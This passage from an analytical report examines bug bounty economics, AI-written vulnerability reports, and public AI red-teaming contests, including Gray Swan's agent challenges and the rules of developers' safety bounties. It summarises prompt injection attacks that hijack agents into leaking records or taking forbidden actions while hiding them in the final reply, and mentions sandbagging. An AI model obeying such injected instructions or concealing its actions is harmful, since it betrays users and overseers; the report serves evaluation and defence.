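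Within a single program, each hunter soon runs out of finds. A hunter's tenth find was only about 1.4% as frequent as a first, according to the trend that Maillart and his co-authors fitted. Total earnings after ten finds were about 25 times the earnings from one. Multiplying the two gives their expected payoff, which was only about a third as high for ten finds as for one. For hunters who spread their work over several programs, a tenth find was about 9% as frequent as a first, and the expected payoff was about 1.5 times as high for ten finds as for one. These figures leave out search time. If later bugs take longer to find, staying with one program is even less attractive.

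A new program offers code in which nobody has yet collected the easy rewards. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at every existing program. Newer programs lost the most, although Maillart and his co-authors had expected older ones to. Perhaps the hunters inclined to leave the older programs had already gone.

A drop in reports is poor evidence that a system is running out of failures, because the bounty hunters may have gone elsewhere. An AI developer whose bounty draws fewer reports could check whether they have left by planting a few flaws of known difficulty and seeing whether anyone reports them.

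Maillart and his co-authors argue that each bug hunter has particular skills and ways of thinking, and finds few more bugs after exhausting them. They advise organisers to spend more on recruiting people who have never examined the product than on keeping hunters who have done well. They also criticise Uber for using its bounty to pick people to hire, because this could discourage hunters who don't expect a job offer.

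The payment records support using a changing crowd over a fixed one of the same size. They don't show that a large enough crowd would find every bug, because they include only the bugs that somebody found.

### Google's higher rewards

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least important targets stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months starting that July. The data cover 957 distinct bugs from 487 researchers, excluding any from special grants or in-person events.

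They measured the response as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the average payment goes with only 20% more bugs.

| Kind of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, then 48.3 | $1,507, then $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
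| High or critical severity | 9.9, then 15.3 | $2,292, then $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional merit | 1.5, then 4.7 | $5,064, then $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top-tier targets | about 0.3, then 3.3 | up about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Severity describes how much damage an attack could do, while the tier describes the importance of the system it affects. The rate of bugs found in top-tier targets rose about tenfold, but the shares that Wang and colleagues give imply only about six such bugs in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after it. These small counts explain why the interval for the elasticity is so wide. We can be fairly confident that reports of these bugs rose much faster than payments, but the estimate of 7.24 is little use for predicting the effect of another increase.

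The entry model would also predict a jump from almost nothing for hard bugs once the prize is high enough to make searching worthwhile.

Google received 37% more bugs a month overall, and its monthly payments for them rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. If the new rewards caused all the extra bugs, each one cost about $11,500, more than seven times the old average payment, because Google also paid more for bugs it would have received anyway. But Google also got a better mix of bugs, so the cost per extra bug makes the change look worse than it was.

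Hunters also appear to have shifted their effort. Bugs in ordinary Google applications, the third tier down, fell from about 29% of the total to 14%. The monthly number of these bugs fell by about a third, even though many of the rewards for them had risen. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of shift when one task starts to pay much better than another. Google may consider the shift an improvement, because its engineers also have to sort through reports on less important targets.

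### How much the higher rewards caused

To test whether the rewards had caused the increase, Wang and colleagues fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to those after it, then measured the jump between the two lines. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that the count would have continued smoothly through July without the new rewards. For all bugs, they estimated a jump of 10 a month, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. The jump for high and critical severity bugs was also far from significant. For top-tier targets, the jump was 2.3 a month and significant at the 5% level.

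This method may miss a real effect, because a hard bug can take months to find and hunters need time to hear about the new rewards. It can also pick up the effects of other changes. In October 2024, Google launched a separate bounty with similar rewards for its Cloud products, and the publicity may have brought in more reports. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs, the total number of bugs no longer rose, but top-tier bugs and reports of exceptional merit still did. A large grant in December complicates that analysis because it drew some of the best hunters away from the main program.

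Two other Google bounties that left their posted rewards unchanged offer a rough comparison. Their monthly finds rose by 11%, which could be chance, but their average payment rose by 76%, presumably because hunters sent in more valuable bugs. Since the average payment depends on what hunters find as well as on what the company offers, these elasticities don't measure the response to price alone. Google also described its top tier differently in the new reward table, which might account for some of the increase in that tier but wouldn't explain the increase in reports of exceptional merit.

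The number of new researchers per month stayed about the same. But a small group of those who joined after the change were unusually productive, and none of the most productive had moved over from another Google bounty. Hunters who had taken part before also found more top-tier bugs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that bug hunters fall into two groups. Professionals rely on bounties for income and go where the pay is best. Incidental hunters come across a bug while using a product and report it if the reward is worth the effort. If so, a much larger reward would attract a few more professionals but not many more hunters overall. Raising the top reward may therefore help an AI developer a lot if it wants a few very skilled attackers, but only a little if it wants thousands of people to try its product in unfamiliar languages.

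Hunters found fewer top-tier bugs later in 2025, perhaps because they had already found the easier ones. By then other companies had raised their rewards and hunters had started using AI tools, so Wang and colleagues don't attribute the later figures to Google's rewards.

### AI-written reports

A language model can write a convincing report about a bug that doesn't exist, and a person who knows the code then has to work out why it is wrong. Turso, a database company, said that a bad report might take its sender a minute and cost its own staff hours, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*

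The open-source tool curl has an unusually detailed public record of what followed. In May 2026, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024 and twice the rate in 2025. The reports were mostly good by then, though they had not been a few months earlier.

The curl bounty opened in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In its earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. One week in January 2026 began with seven reports in 16 hours (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 16 January). Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

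The maintainers stopped paying at the end of January and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Fewer reports came in. They returned to HackerOne in March because GitHub lacked features they needed, but they still paid nothing. According to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that described real vulnerabilities recovered to 15 or 16%. That is one in every six or seven reports, compared with fewer than one in 20 the year before. These figures imply that confirmed vulnerabilities were arriving more than six times as fast as in 2025.

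Rewards can't explain this increase, because no rewards were being offered. Stenberg says almost every report now involves AI and most are of very high quality. The tools had probably improved, though ending the rewards may also have driven away people who sent junk hoping to be paid. Since the rewards, the platform and the tools all changed within a few months, nobody can say how much each contributed.

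It also isn't clear how typical curl was. Its reports rose sharply in 2025, but reports to other open-source bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, were flat or slightly down, according to HackerOne's figures. By April 2026, however, maintainers of more than 25 projects had told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were also seeing the newer trend of more and better reports.

Even the good reports tend to overstate their findings. In one batch of 45 AI-made findings on curl, Stenberg and his colleagues judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, five to be vulnerabilities, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Fixing ordinary bugs still improves the program. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an interview in which Stenberg said he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections before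 the bounty closed.

The last curl vulnerability that the project rated as high severity dates from October 2023. AI tools may be better at finding mild flaws than severe ones, or curl may have few severe ones left after almost 30 years of careful work. The curl figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Triage and program closures

Several other programs closed or changed their rules in 2026. The dates come from IT Brew, TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, and Stenberg's writing, including *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

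| Date in 2026 | Program | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | curl | Ended all rewards |
| March | Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards | HackerOne paused new submissions |
| 30 April | Google's Chrome and Android bounties | Google put more weight on bugs that AI tools struggle to find, and asked for short reports with a way to reproduce the bug |
| 12 May | Turso | Announced the end of its bounty |
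| 15 May | GitHub | Redefined a strong report, and replaced money with merchandise for low-risk finds |
| 1 July | curl | Stopped accepting vulnerability reports until 3 August |
| 1 October | Google's open-source bounty | Stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities |

Google said that the "vast majority" of the automated reports to its open-source bounty were invalid. It had already warned in March about invented bugs and trivial ones (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Wang and colleagues had used the open-source bounty as one of their two comparison programs in 2024. Intel has also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but the company hasn't confirmed that AI was the reason (Tom's Hardware, *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*).

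Google complained about the quality of reports while it was still paying for them, whereas curl's reports improved while it was not paying. This fits the view that rewards attract junk, but Google's bounty covers many projects, and a maintainer who knows one program well may be quicker to see the value in an imperfect report. A developer could learn more by removing rewards from a random half of its projects and comparing the reports each half receives.

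Good reports take work too. For each confirmed vulnerability, Stenberg has to judge its importance, write a patch, find when the flaw entered the code, publish an explanation and correspond with the person who reported it. In May he was spending almost all his working days on this, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

The curl maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports. They expected a backlog when they reopened on 3 August, but received only seven reports in the first week, according to *Daniel's week* for 8 August (Stenberg, 2026). One described a real vulnerability, of low severity. In *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), he summed up the month as "fine". Hunters apparently hadn't saved up many finds, perhaps because they had moved to other projects. The pause probably did curl little harm, though its maintainers can't know what people would have reported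 in July.

The same tools are useful to paid teams. TechRadar reports that Microsoft, which started using Anthropic's Mythos model around April 2026, fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update for March, 167 in April and 966 in September. These counts can rise for other reasons, but an increase this large suggests that staff with AI tools can now find many bugs that companies used to learn about from outsiders. Repairing the bugs is harder to automate. In a test by 1Password researchers, about half of the AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw.

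AI may also reduce the variety that makes a crowd useful. Stenberg notes that reporters now easily produce very detailed duplicates of each other's reports, perhaps because many of them run the same models. Attackers can run those models too, so they are more likely to find the same bugs, which makes a quick patch more valuable.

### Why software bugs suit bounties

Even with these problems, bounties suit software security because a judge can usually test a claim directly. A good report contains steps or a short program that triggers the bug, which an engineer can run on the same version of the software. At Google, engineers try to reproduce the bug and assess its impact before a panel decides on the reward. Requiring every report to include a way to reproduce the bug therefore screens out many invented bugs. Daniel Andrew, head of security at the company Intruder, told IT Brew that this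 requirement might exclude some kinds of bugs, but that these would typically be less important. For AI systems, it could exclude some of the most important failures, such as sandbagging.

Developers can usually tell when two software reports describe the same bug, because one change to the code fixes both. This lets them pay the first finder and reject duplicates without much argument. Duplicate jailbreaks are harder to identify, because the same jailbreak can be worded in many ways.

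Once engineers have patched a software bug and checked the patch, the bug is normally gone, so each reward pays for a lasting improvement and later bug hunters have to look for something new. But an AI model trained to refuse one harmful prompt may still answer a reworded version, so a developer can pay repeatedly for the same failure.

Outsiders can read the same open-source code as its engineers, so bug hunters who worked on Chromium or curl could trace a suspicious result to the lines that caused it. Nobody can do this with black-box access to an AI model, and even someone who has the model's weights can't look up a line that makes it favour one group of loan applicants over another.

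## What public red-teaming events and competitions find

The largest public red-teaming events have collected tens of thousands of successful attacks. The number of different failures the events found is much harder to determine, because one weakness in a model can produce thousands of successful attacks.

### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the company Gray Swan ran the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, sponsored by Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants tried to make AI agents break the rules of their jobs. They attacked 22 models, some unreleased, in 44 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, the agent worked as a medical clerk, and participants had to get another patient's records from it. In another, the agent sold insulin, and participants had to make it charge ten times the legal maximum.

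According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break AI agents, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour the organisers had chosen. Anthropic's Claude models resisted best, but larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

The scenarios covered four kinds of behaviour. Attacks succeeded in 17% of user sessions aimed at obtaining confidential information, 16% of those aimed at a forbidden action, 9% of those aimed at forbidden content, and 7% of those aimed at making the agent pursue a goal that conflicted with its rules. Most of this difference comes from how participants attacked. Direct attacks in conversation succeeded in 4% to 8% of sessions across all four categories. Attacks that hid instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in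 16% to 37% of sessions across the first three categories, and the organisers report no such attacks in the fourth.

The $171,800 prize fund rewarded the number and speed of successful attacks, and being the first to break a model. Gray Swan also offered $10,000 to people who found agents refusing harmless requests, and $100 each to the first 50 newcomers who succeeded. Refusals needed a separate prize because people paid only for making a model misbehave have no reason to report that it is too cautious. The rules required each person's examples of needless refusals to be meaningfully distinct.

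AI systems judged the attacks first, and participants could appeal to human experts. The American institute joined the British one as a judge only on 2 April, four days before the challenge ended (Gray Swan, 2025). Participants were unlikely to appeal decisions in their favour, so the total probably includes some attacks that a careful expert would have rejected.

The challenge also produced a test that developers can rerun. The organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge, selected 4,700 and tried them on 19 models, including two that weren't in the challenge. Models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all behaviours with ten.

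### Later contests

Gray Swan held a successor competition late in 2025, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent reads. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it. A real victim would see an ordinary answer and would not know there was a failure to report. Contestants could recognise these failures because they knew which action to look for, and the contest software checked whether the agent had taken it.

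| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge, spring 2025 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize fund | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | $2.80 | $4.60 |
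| Prize money per participant | $86 | $86 |

Models may have kept improving despite the similar success rates. The later contest made attacks harder by requiring contestants to conceal them, but easier by showing contestants the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause.

Prize money per participant was almost identical in the two contests. The entry model for bounties predicts this if taking part required about the same time and effort in both, but two contests are too few to confirm that explanation.

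In the later contest, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the comparison, and Opus in 13. The organisers gave each model a random name for each contestant, so nobody could deliberately target a particular company. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and success rates were not clearly related to the number of attackers.

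These rates are better for ranking models than for predicting how often attacks on real products succeed. Real attackers usually know less about an agent's conversation than the competitors did, and they have to get past filters that the organisers asked developers to switch off. The organisers also disabled extended reasoning in most models and scored each attack only once, although many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. Several of these successes would not qualify for OpenAI's public bounty, which requires some attacks to work at least half the time.

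The contest has become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Reflection AI, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). It tests agents as companies deploy them, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of the earlier design. At $86 in prize money per participant, it would attract about 3,500 people. A much smaller turnout would suggest that attacking current agents takes more time or skill.

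Smaller events also continue. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that about 130 people joined a challenge to attack telecommunications companies' language models at the MWC technology fair in Barcelona in March 2026, and that 78 of them submitted substantive results. The winner received €1,000. The organisers passed the findings to the companies without publishing them or ranking the models. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but it also prevents outsiders from judging what the event found.

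### Attacks and distinct failures

In the late 2025 contest, successes rose almost in proportion to attempts, whereas finds in software bounties slow soon after launch. Contestants may have been finding the same failures repeatedly, so the steady rise doesn't show that many were left to find. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies of attacks on the same model in the same scenario, so a reworded attack counted as a new success. They later identified a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

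Contestants produced 1,433 winning attacks in a 2026 competition that Lambda, a computing company, ran with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that a "meaningful share" of these attacks did not depend on the agent's job, and that the same persuasive tactic worked on both an expenses assistant and a stock-ordering agent.

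Counting techniques instead of successes would probably understate the number of failures, because a fix for one version of an attack may not stop the others. The number of scenarios in which contestants broke a model is closer to a measure of coverage, because the total number of scenarios is known. But a scenario that nobody broke isn't necessarily safe. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario if they spread them evenly across the 37 scenarios. If 0.9% of attempts on a scenario would succeed, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no success in 324 attempts. The results therefore can't confidently rule out a success rate of 0.9%, nearly twice the model's average across all scenarios, for any one of the 24 that nobody broke.

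The scenarios seem to differ in difficulty. If all 37 had been equally hard, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding in each, we would expect about seven to have no successful attacks, but 24 did. However, contestants could choose where to attack, and some may have kept attacking scenarios in which they had already succeeded. That would leave the others with far fewer than 324 attempts.

Developers learned more about other models from attacks that broke Opus, the strongest model. Of those saved attacks, 44% to 81% also worked on other models, depending on the model. None of the saved attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on strong models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. Another possible reason is that all the Opus attacks came from the 13 scenarios in which it failed, and any model may be easier to attack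 in those scenarios. In either case, prizes for total successes encourage people to attack weak models, and a developer with a strong model learns very little from those attacks.

Contests for conventional security flaws pay far more for each find. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, which included AI coding agents for the first time, experts won close to $1.3 million for 47 previously unknown flaws in business and AI software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026). That is almost $28,000 per flaw, compared with $3 to $5 for each successful attack in the Gray Swan contests. These figures exaggerate the difference in cost, because the Gray Swan contests counted every success, including repeated uses of one technique, while Pwn2Own counted new flaws.

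### A few people find the strongest attacks

In the late 2025 contest, one person contributed all 63 of the attacks that worked across 21 scenarios. Three other people each produced all of the attacks in another group that worked across several scenarios and models. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the overall results. The search for powerful techniques therefore looks like Varian's best-shot case, in which the result depends on the most effective searcher.

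The rest of the crowd is still useful because organisers may not know in advance who the best attackers are. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the top performer on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. A developer hiring security specialists would probably never have interviewed him. Through open entry, developers can find people whose ability doesn't show on a CV and then offer them paid work. Gray Swan invites its best contestants to join private tests, and in 2025 it offered the top ten contestants fast-tracked job interviews with the company or the British institute.

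Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack AI systems, though his evidence is mostly his own experience. At Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some Chinese open-source models within minutes and could usually break models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker has to prepare the websites, files or images that the agent will encounter. Gray Swan's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson says it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people involved. The company's new platform has permanent exercises for beginners.

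If he is right, public contests will gradually become more like paid expert review, with a small group of specialists competing for large prizes. They would still be useful for testing whether a determined attacker can break an agent. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them for that purpose because real attackers, unlike a fixed set of test attacks, keep adapting to new defences. But a contest that depends on a few dozen specialists is less likely to find failures that only show up in unfamiliar languages or everyday use.

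### Exercises for the general public

Some organisers have tried to recruit ordinary people instead of skilled attackers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three such efforts in which the non-profit Humane Intelligence worked with governments.

The first was part of the ARIA pilot (Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI) run by NIST, the American standards agency, in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join online, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in three scenarios chosen by NIST. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

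Humane Intelligence then drew a team from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. The team tested office software from four companies against six categories of risk and assessed whether those categories were useful for red-teaming.

At the end of 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge on bias across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region, partly in person and partly online. A team that works only in English can't test for bias in other languages, and even a translator may not know that a phrase is insulting in one country and harmless in another. The strongest reason to recruit widely is that reviewers who work in a new language can find failures that the existing reviewers could not have recognised.

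Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises bring in knowledge of local norms that developers lack, and that the Singapore data has been useful for building further tests. This is plausible, but they don't name any failure that participants found and specialists had missed, or say how many reports were valid in any of the three exercises. The exercises show that governments can recruit the public for this work, but not yet that the public finds new failures.

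The choice of scenarios also limited what the ARIA participants could find. Almost anyone can recognise a spoiler, but it may take a dietitian to notice that a meal plan is dangerous for someone with kidney disease. None of the three scenarios involved a job application, so no participant could have discovered that a model discriminates between job applicants.

### How instructions shape the findings

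The instructions that participants receive can also affect what they find. Feffer and colleagues, whose November 2026 experiment had an AI model carry out attacks under 45 sets of instructions, measured how often those attacks produced a harmful answer. Their review of earlier practice covered 38 exercises with human attackers and 190 automated methods. They took the original instructions from five of the human exercises, then had a model rewrite them for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) and three levels of detail. The attacks had these success rates:

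| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Description of the risk | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of attacks or topics | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The small rise from intermediate to narrow descriptions came entirely from psychological harm, where the rate rose from 16% to 23%. For the other two kinds of harm, the rate fell each time the description became narrower. Naming a notorious danger, such as a particular poison, probably made well-guarded models more likely to refuse.

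Examples appear to have the largest effect, but the evidence is weak. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but whether there were examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts they started from, so something else about those texts could have caused the difference. The features in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in results. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

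The same attacker therefore got noticeably different results when organisers asked for a different harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage depends largely on how an exercise is designed, and that an exercise can't show the absence of harms that participants weren't asked to look for. Organisers should publish their instructions along with their results, since a low success rate may be due as much to the instructions as to the model.

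All the attackers in the experiment were AI models, so people might respond differently to the instructions. A person with vague instructions may draw on her own experience, or ignore the instructions and try whatever interests her. The experiment measured how often attacks worked, and instructions could raise that rate while leading attackers to find fewer kinds of failure.

### Does a diverse crowd search more widely?

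Supporters of public red-teaming often argue that people with different backgrounds will look for failures in different places. Feffer and colleagues' experiment shows that findings can vary without any variety among the attackers, though this doesn't refute the argument. To test whether diversity alone widens coverage, we would need to give a diverse group and a uniform group the same instructions.

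The closest evidence with human attackers comes from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), an older Google DeepMind project that compared sets of red-teaming data. In January 2024 the team paid 225 people by the hour to hold 8,360 conversations with a language model. Software wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining settings at random, such as which rule to make the model break and which demographic group to target. The team then sorted samples from four sets of conversations into 20 groups by topic. The sets came from their own project, an earlier Anthropic exercise, the public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and ordinary users who had flagged conversations as unsatisfactory.

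The Anthropic and DEF CON exercises gave attackers more freedom, but their conversations still clustered around certain topics. Anthropic's testers mostly sought help with malicious acts, crime and explicit stories, while DEF CON visitors often tried to get passwords and personal data. The five most common topics made up 71% of Anthropic's sample, 72% of STAR's and 62% of DEF CON's, so the DEF CON conversations were only somewhat more varied. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage, and that detailed ones let the organiser choose which areas people test.

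All three groups of red-teamers largely missed the topics that users flagged most. Three topics (requests for advice, questions about software and images, and cases where the model couldn't respond) made up 49% of flagged conversations, but only about 1% of STAR's conversations and less than 1% of each of the other two groups' conversations. A more diverse crowd might not have closed this gap, because red-teamers try to make a model do something harmful, while many users want a useful answer. Some of the gap may also come from STAR participants being unable to upload files, and from differences in writing style between testers and users.

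STAR also tested whether the attackers' demographic group affected their success. Members of the targeted group carried out about half of the attacks, and outsiders carried out the rest. Their success rates did not differ significantly. So for hate speech and stereotypes in English, recruiting attackers by demographic group did not make attacks work more often, although it may have changed what attackers tried.

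Identity mattered more when people judged the results. Judges from the targeted group said the model had broken a rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for other judges. (One passage of the paper gives 30% for the other judges, but the results for hate speech and stereotypes fit 39% better.) The difference was clear for hate speech, at 50% and 41%, but could be due to chance for stereotypes. Judges from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while other judges more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

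An organiser who uses only outsiders as judges would therefore lose some of the participants' valid reports of hate speech. If 1,000 conversations contain attempts to produce hate speech, outsiders would flag about 410 and members of the group about 500, so changing the judges would add about 90 reports without any further searching.

Weidinger and colleagues also used structured instructions to look for failures that no single conversation would reveal. They assigned targets at random, so they could compare how often the model produced stereotypes about different groups. It did so more often about women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender alone showed a significant difference. This finding was exploratory, but it would be hard to obtain at an open event, where visitors choose their own targets and too few may test each combination of race and gender.

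Professional training probably also affects what people look for, but there is less evidence for this. STAR used doctors and fact-checkers to judge some conversations but didn't compare them with lay judges. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate collections of test prompts. The interviewees' disciplinary background influenced whether they saw red-teaming as open exploration or as sorting outputs into known categories. They also tended to overlook who the user was and the context of the conversation. Because they set the tests that others run, more variety among organisers may widen coverage more than the same variety among participants would, though interviews can't establish how large that effect would be.

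### The missing comparison with experts

Public events rarely give a crowd and selected reviewers the same task, so few allow a direct comparison. The exercises in the United States came close. Humane Intelligence began with 457 volunteers and then selected a team from the best of them, but it also changed the systems, the risks and the working conditions. Even with full results, nobody could tell whether the smaller team had done better because of its skill or because office software is easier to break than a meal planner.

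Gray Swan could run a better test because it operates both public and private contests. Vetted participants in its private contests sign confidentiality agreements, and some attack models that have no safeguards. The company could give a public group and a vetted group the same version of an agent, the same access and the same total budget for prizes or wages. Judges who didn't know which group had sent each report could then sort the successful attacks by technique and record which techniques only one group had found.

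The organisers also couldn't give everyone a list of harmful actions to make the system take, because the test would then compare how well each group attacks known targets. It wouldn't show whether members of the public think of dangers that specialists overlook. Half of each group could work from the list while the other half looked for anything a user might reasonably want the developer to fix.

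## What AI bug bounties pay for and what they have found

AI developers have adapted software bug bounties to their own products, but they pay for only a small part of what can go wrong. The public programs mainly reward attacks that make an AI system harm someone other than the attacker, such as hijacking a user's agent to steal her emails. OpenAI and Anthropic also run private programs for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that make a model answer nearly any forbidden question in a domain.

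### The current rules

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, runs on Bugcrowd and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

OpenAI's biology bounty began as a short contest. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to make GPT-5 answer ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later round into an ongoing private program and raised the prize for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is also private and concentrates on biology.

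Google has run a separate bug bounty for AI since October 2025. It pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

| | OpenAI, safety | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, model safety | Google, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What earns money | Hijacked agents, other material harm by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | Universal jailbreaks that pass a preset biology test; sometimes partial successes | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of biology questions | Harmful actions by AI, theft of data or models, help with phishing, some other abuse |
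| What doesn't | Jailbreaks, rude answers, general product improvements | Other failures | Other failures | Jailbreaks, forbidden content, false statements |
| Top prize | $7,500 | $50,000 | $35,000 | $30,000 |
| Who can enter | Anyone | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Proof | The failure must recur consistently, and hijacking must work at least half the time | Success on OpenAI's test | Answers that score well on Anthropic's internal rubric | A report that the hunter has verified and that shows a clear threat |
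| Disclosure | Only with OpenAI's permission, which it aims to give within 90 days | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement | Allowed after reasonable notice |

OpenAI applies the rules of its older security bounty, including the disclosure terms, to its new safety bounty. Google pays its top prize for reports of harmful actions in major products such as Search and Gmail. Its maximum for reports of sensitive data theft is $15,000, according to SecurityWeek.

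Other developers offered less when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared seven of them in July 2025. Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data. The institute listed no bounty for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu.

### Which classes of failure can earn money

**Failures visible in a single output** are the easiest to report, but most don't qualify for a reward. People can claim one for finding web page text that makes ChatGPT's agent send a stranger's files to an attacker, but usually not for getting the same model to write malicious code or give instructions for a crime. OpenAI's security bounty rules exclude these last two cases, along with hallucinations, and direct people to an unpaid form. The main exception is dangerous biology, but even there the top prizes are for techniques that work on nearly every question.

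**Failures that are visible but rare** mostly fall outside the rules because hunters have to reproduce them. A chatbot that gives a suicidal user dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations is a poor fit for a bounty, since neither the user nor the judge can make it happen again on request. OpenAI accepts some high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits", but the hunter has to show that the result wasn't a fluke. A universal jailbreak may take weeks to find, but it is ideal for a bounty because it may then work nearly every time.

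None of the four programs lists aggregate failures, such as small biases, among the things it pays for, though Twitter's earlier bias bounty did. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A bounty hunter who showed that a model recommended 52% of men and 50% of equally qualified women for a job would struggle to meet the second condition, because nobody knows a discrete step that removes such a gap. She might do better under OpenAI's security rules, which allow rewards for academic research on model safety in "very limited cases".

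**Failures hidden from outsiders** can't earn money in practice, because none of the programs gives hunters the model's internals or the company's records. Anthropic comes closest, giving entrants a free version of its latest model with the same safeguards and sometimes letting them test unreleased safeguards, but they still see only the model's answers. OpenAI pays for outputs that leak proprietary information about a model's reasoning, so someone who exposed the reasoning of a model that was sandbagging might earn a reward, but only for the leak.

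These rules therefore focus paid reviewers on failures they can trigger on purpose and demonstrate to a judge. This helps defend against attackers, who also trigger failures on purpose, but it does much less for users harmed by a model when no attacker is involved.

### Why developers keep the scope narrow

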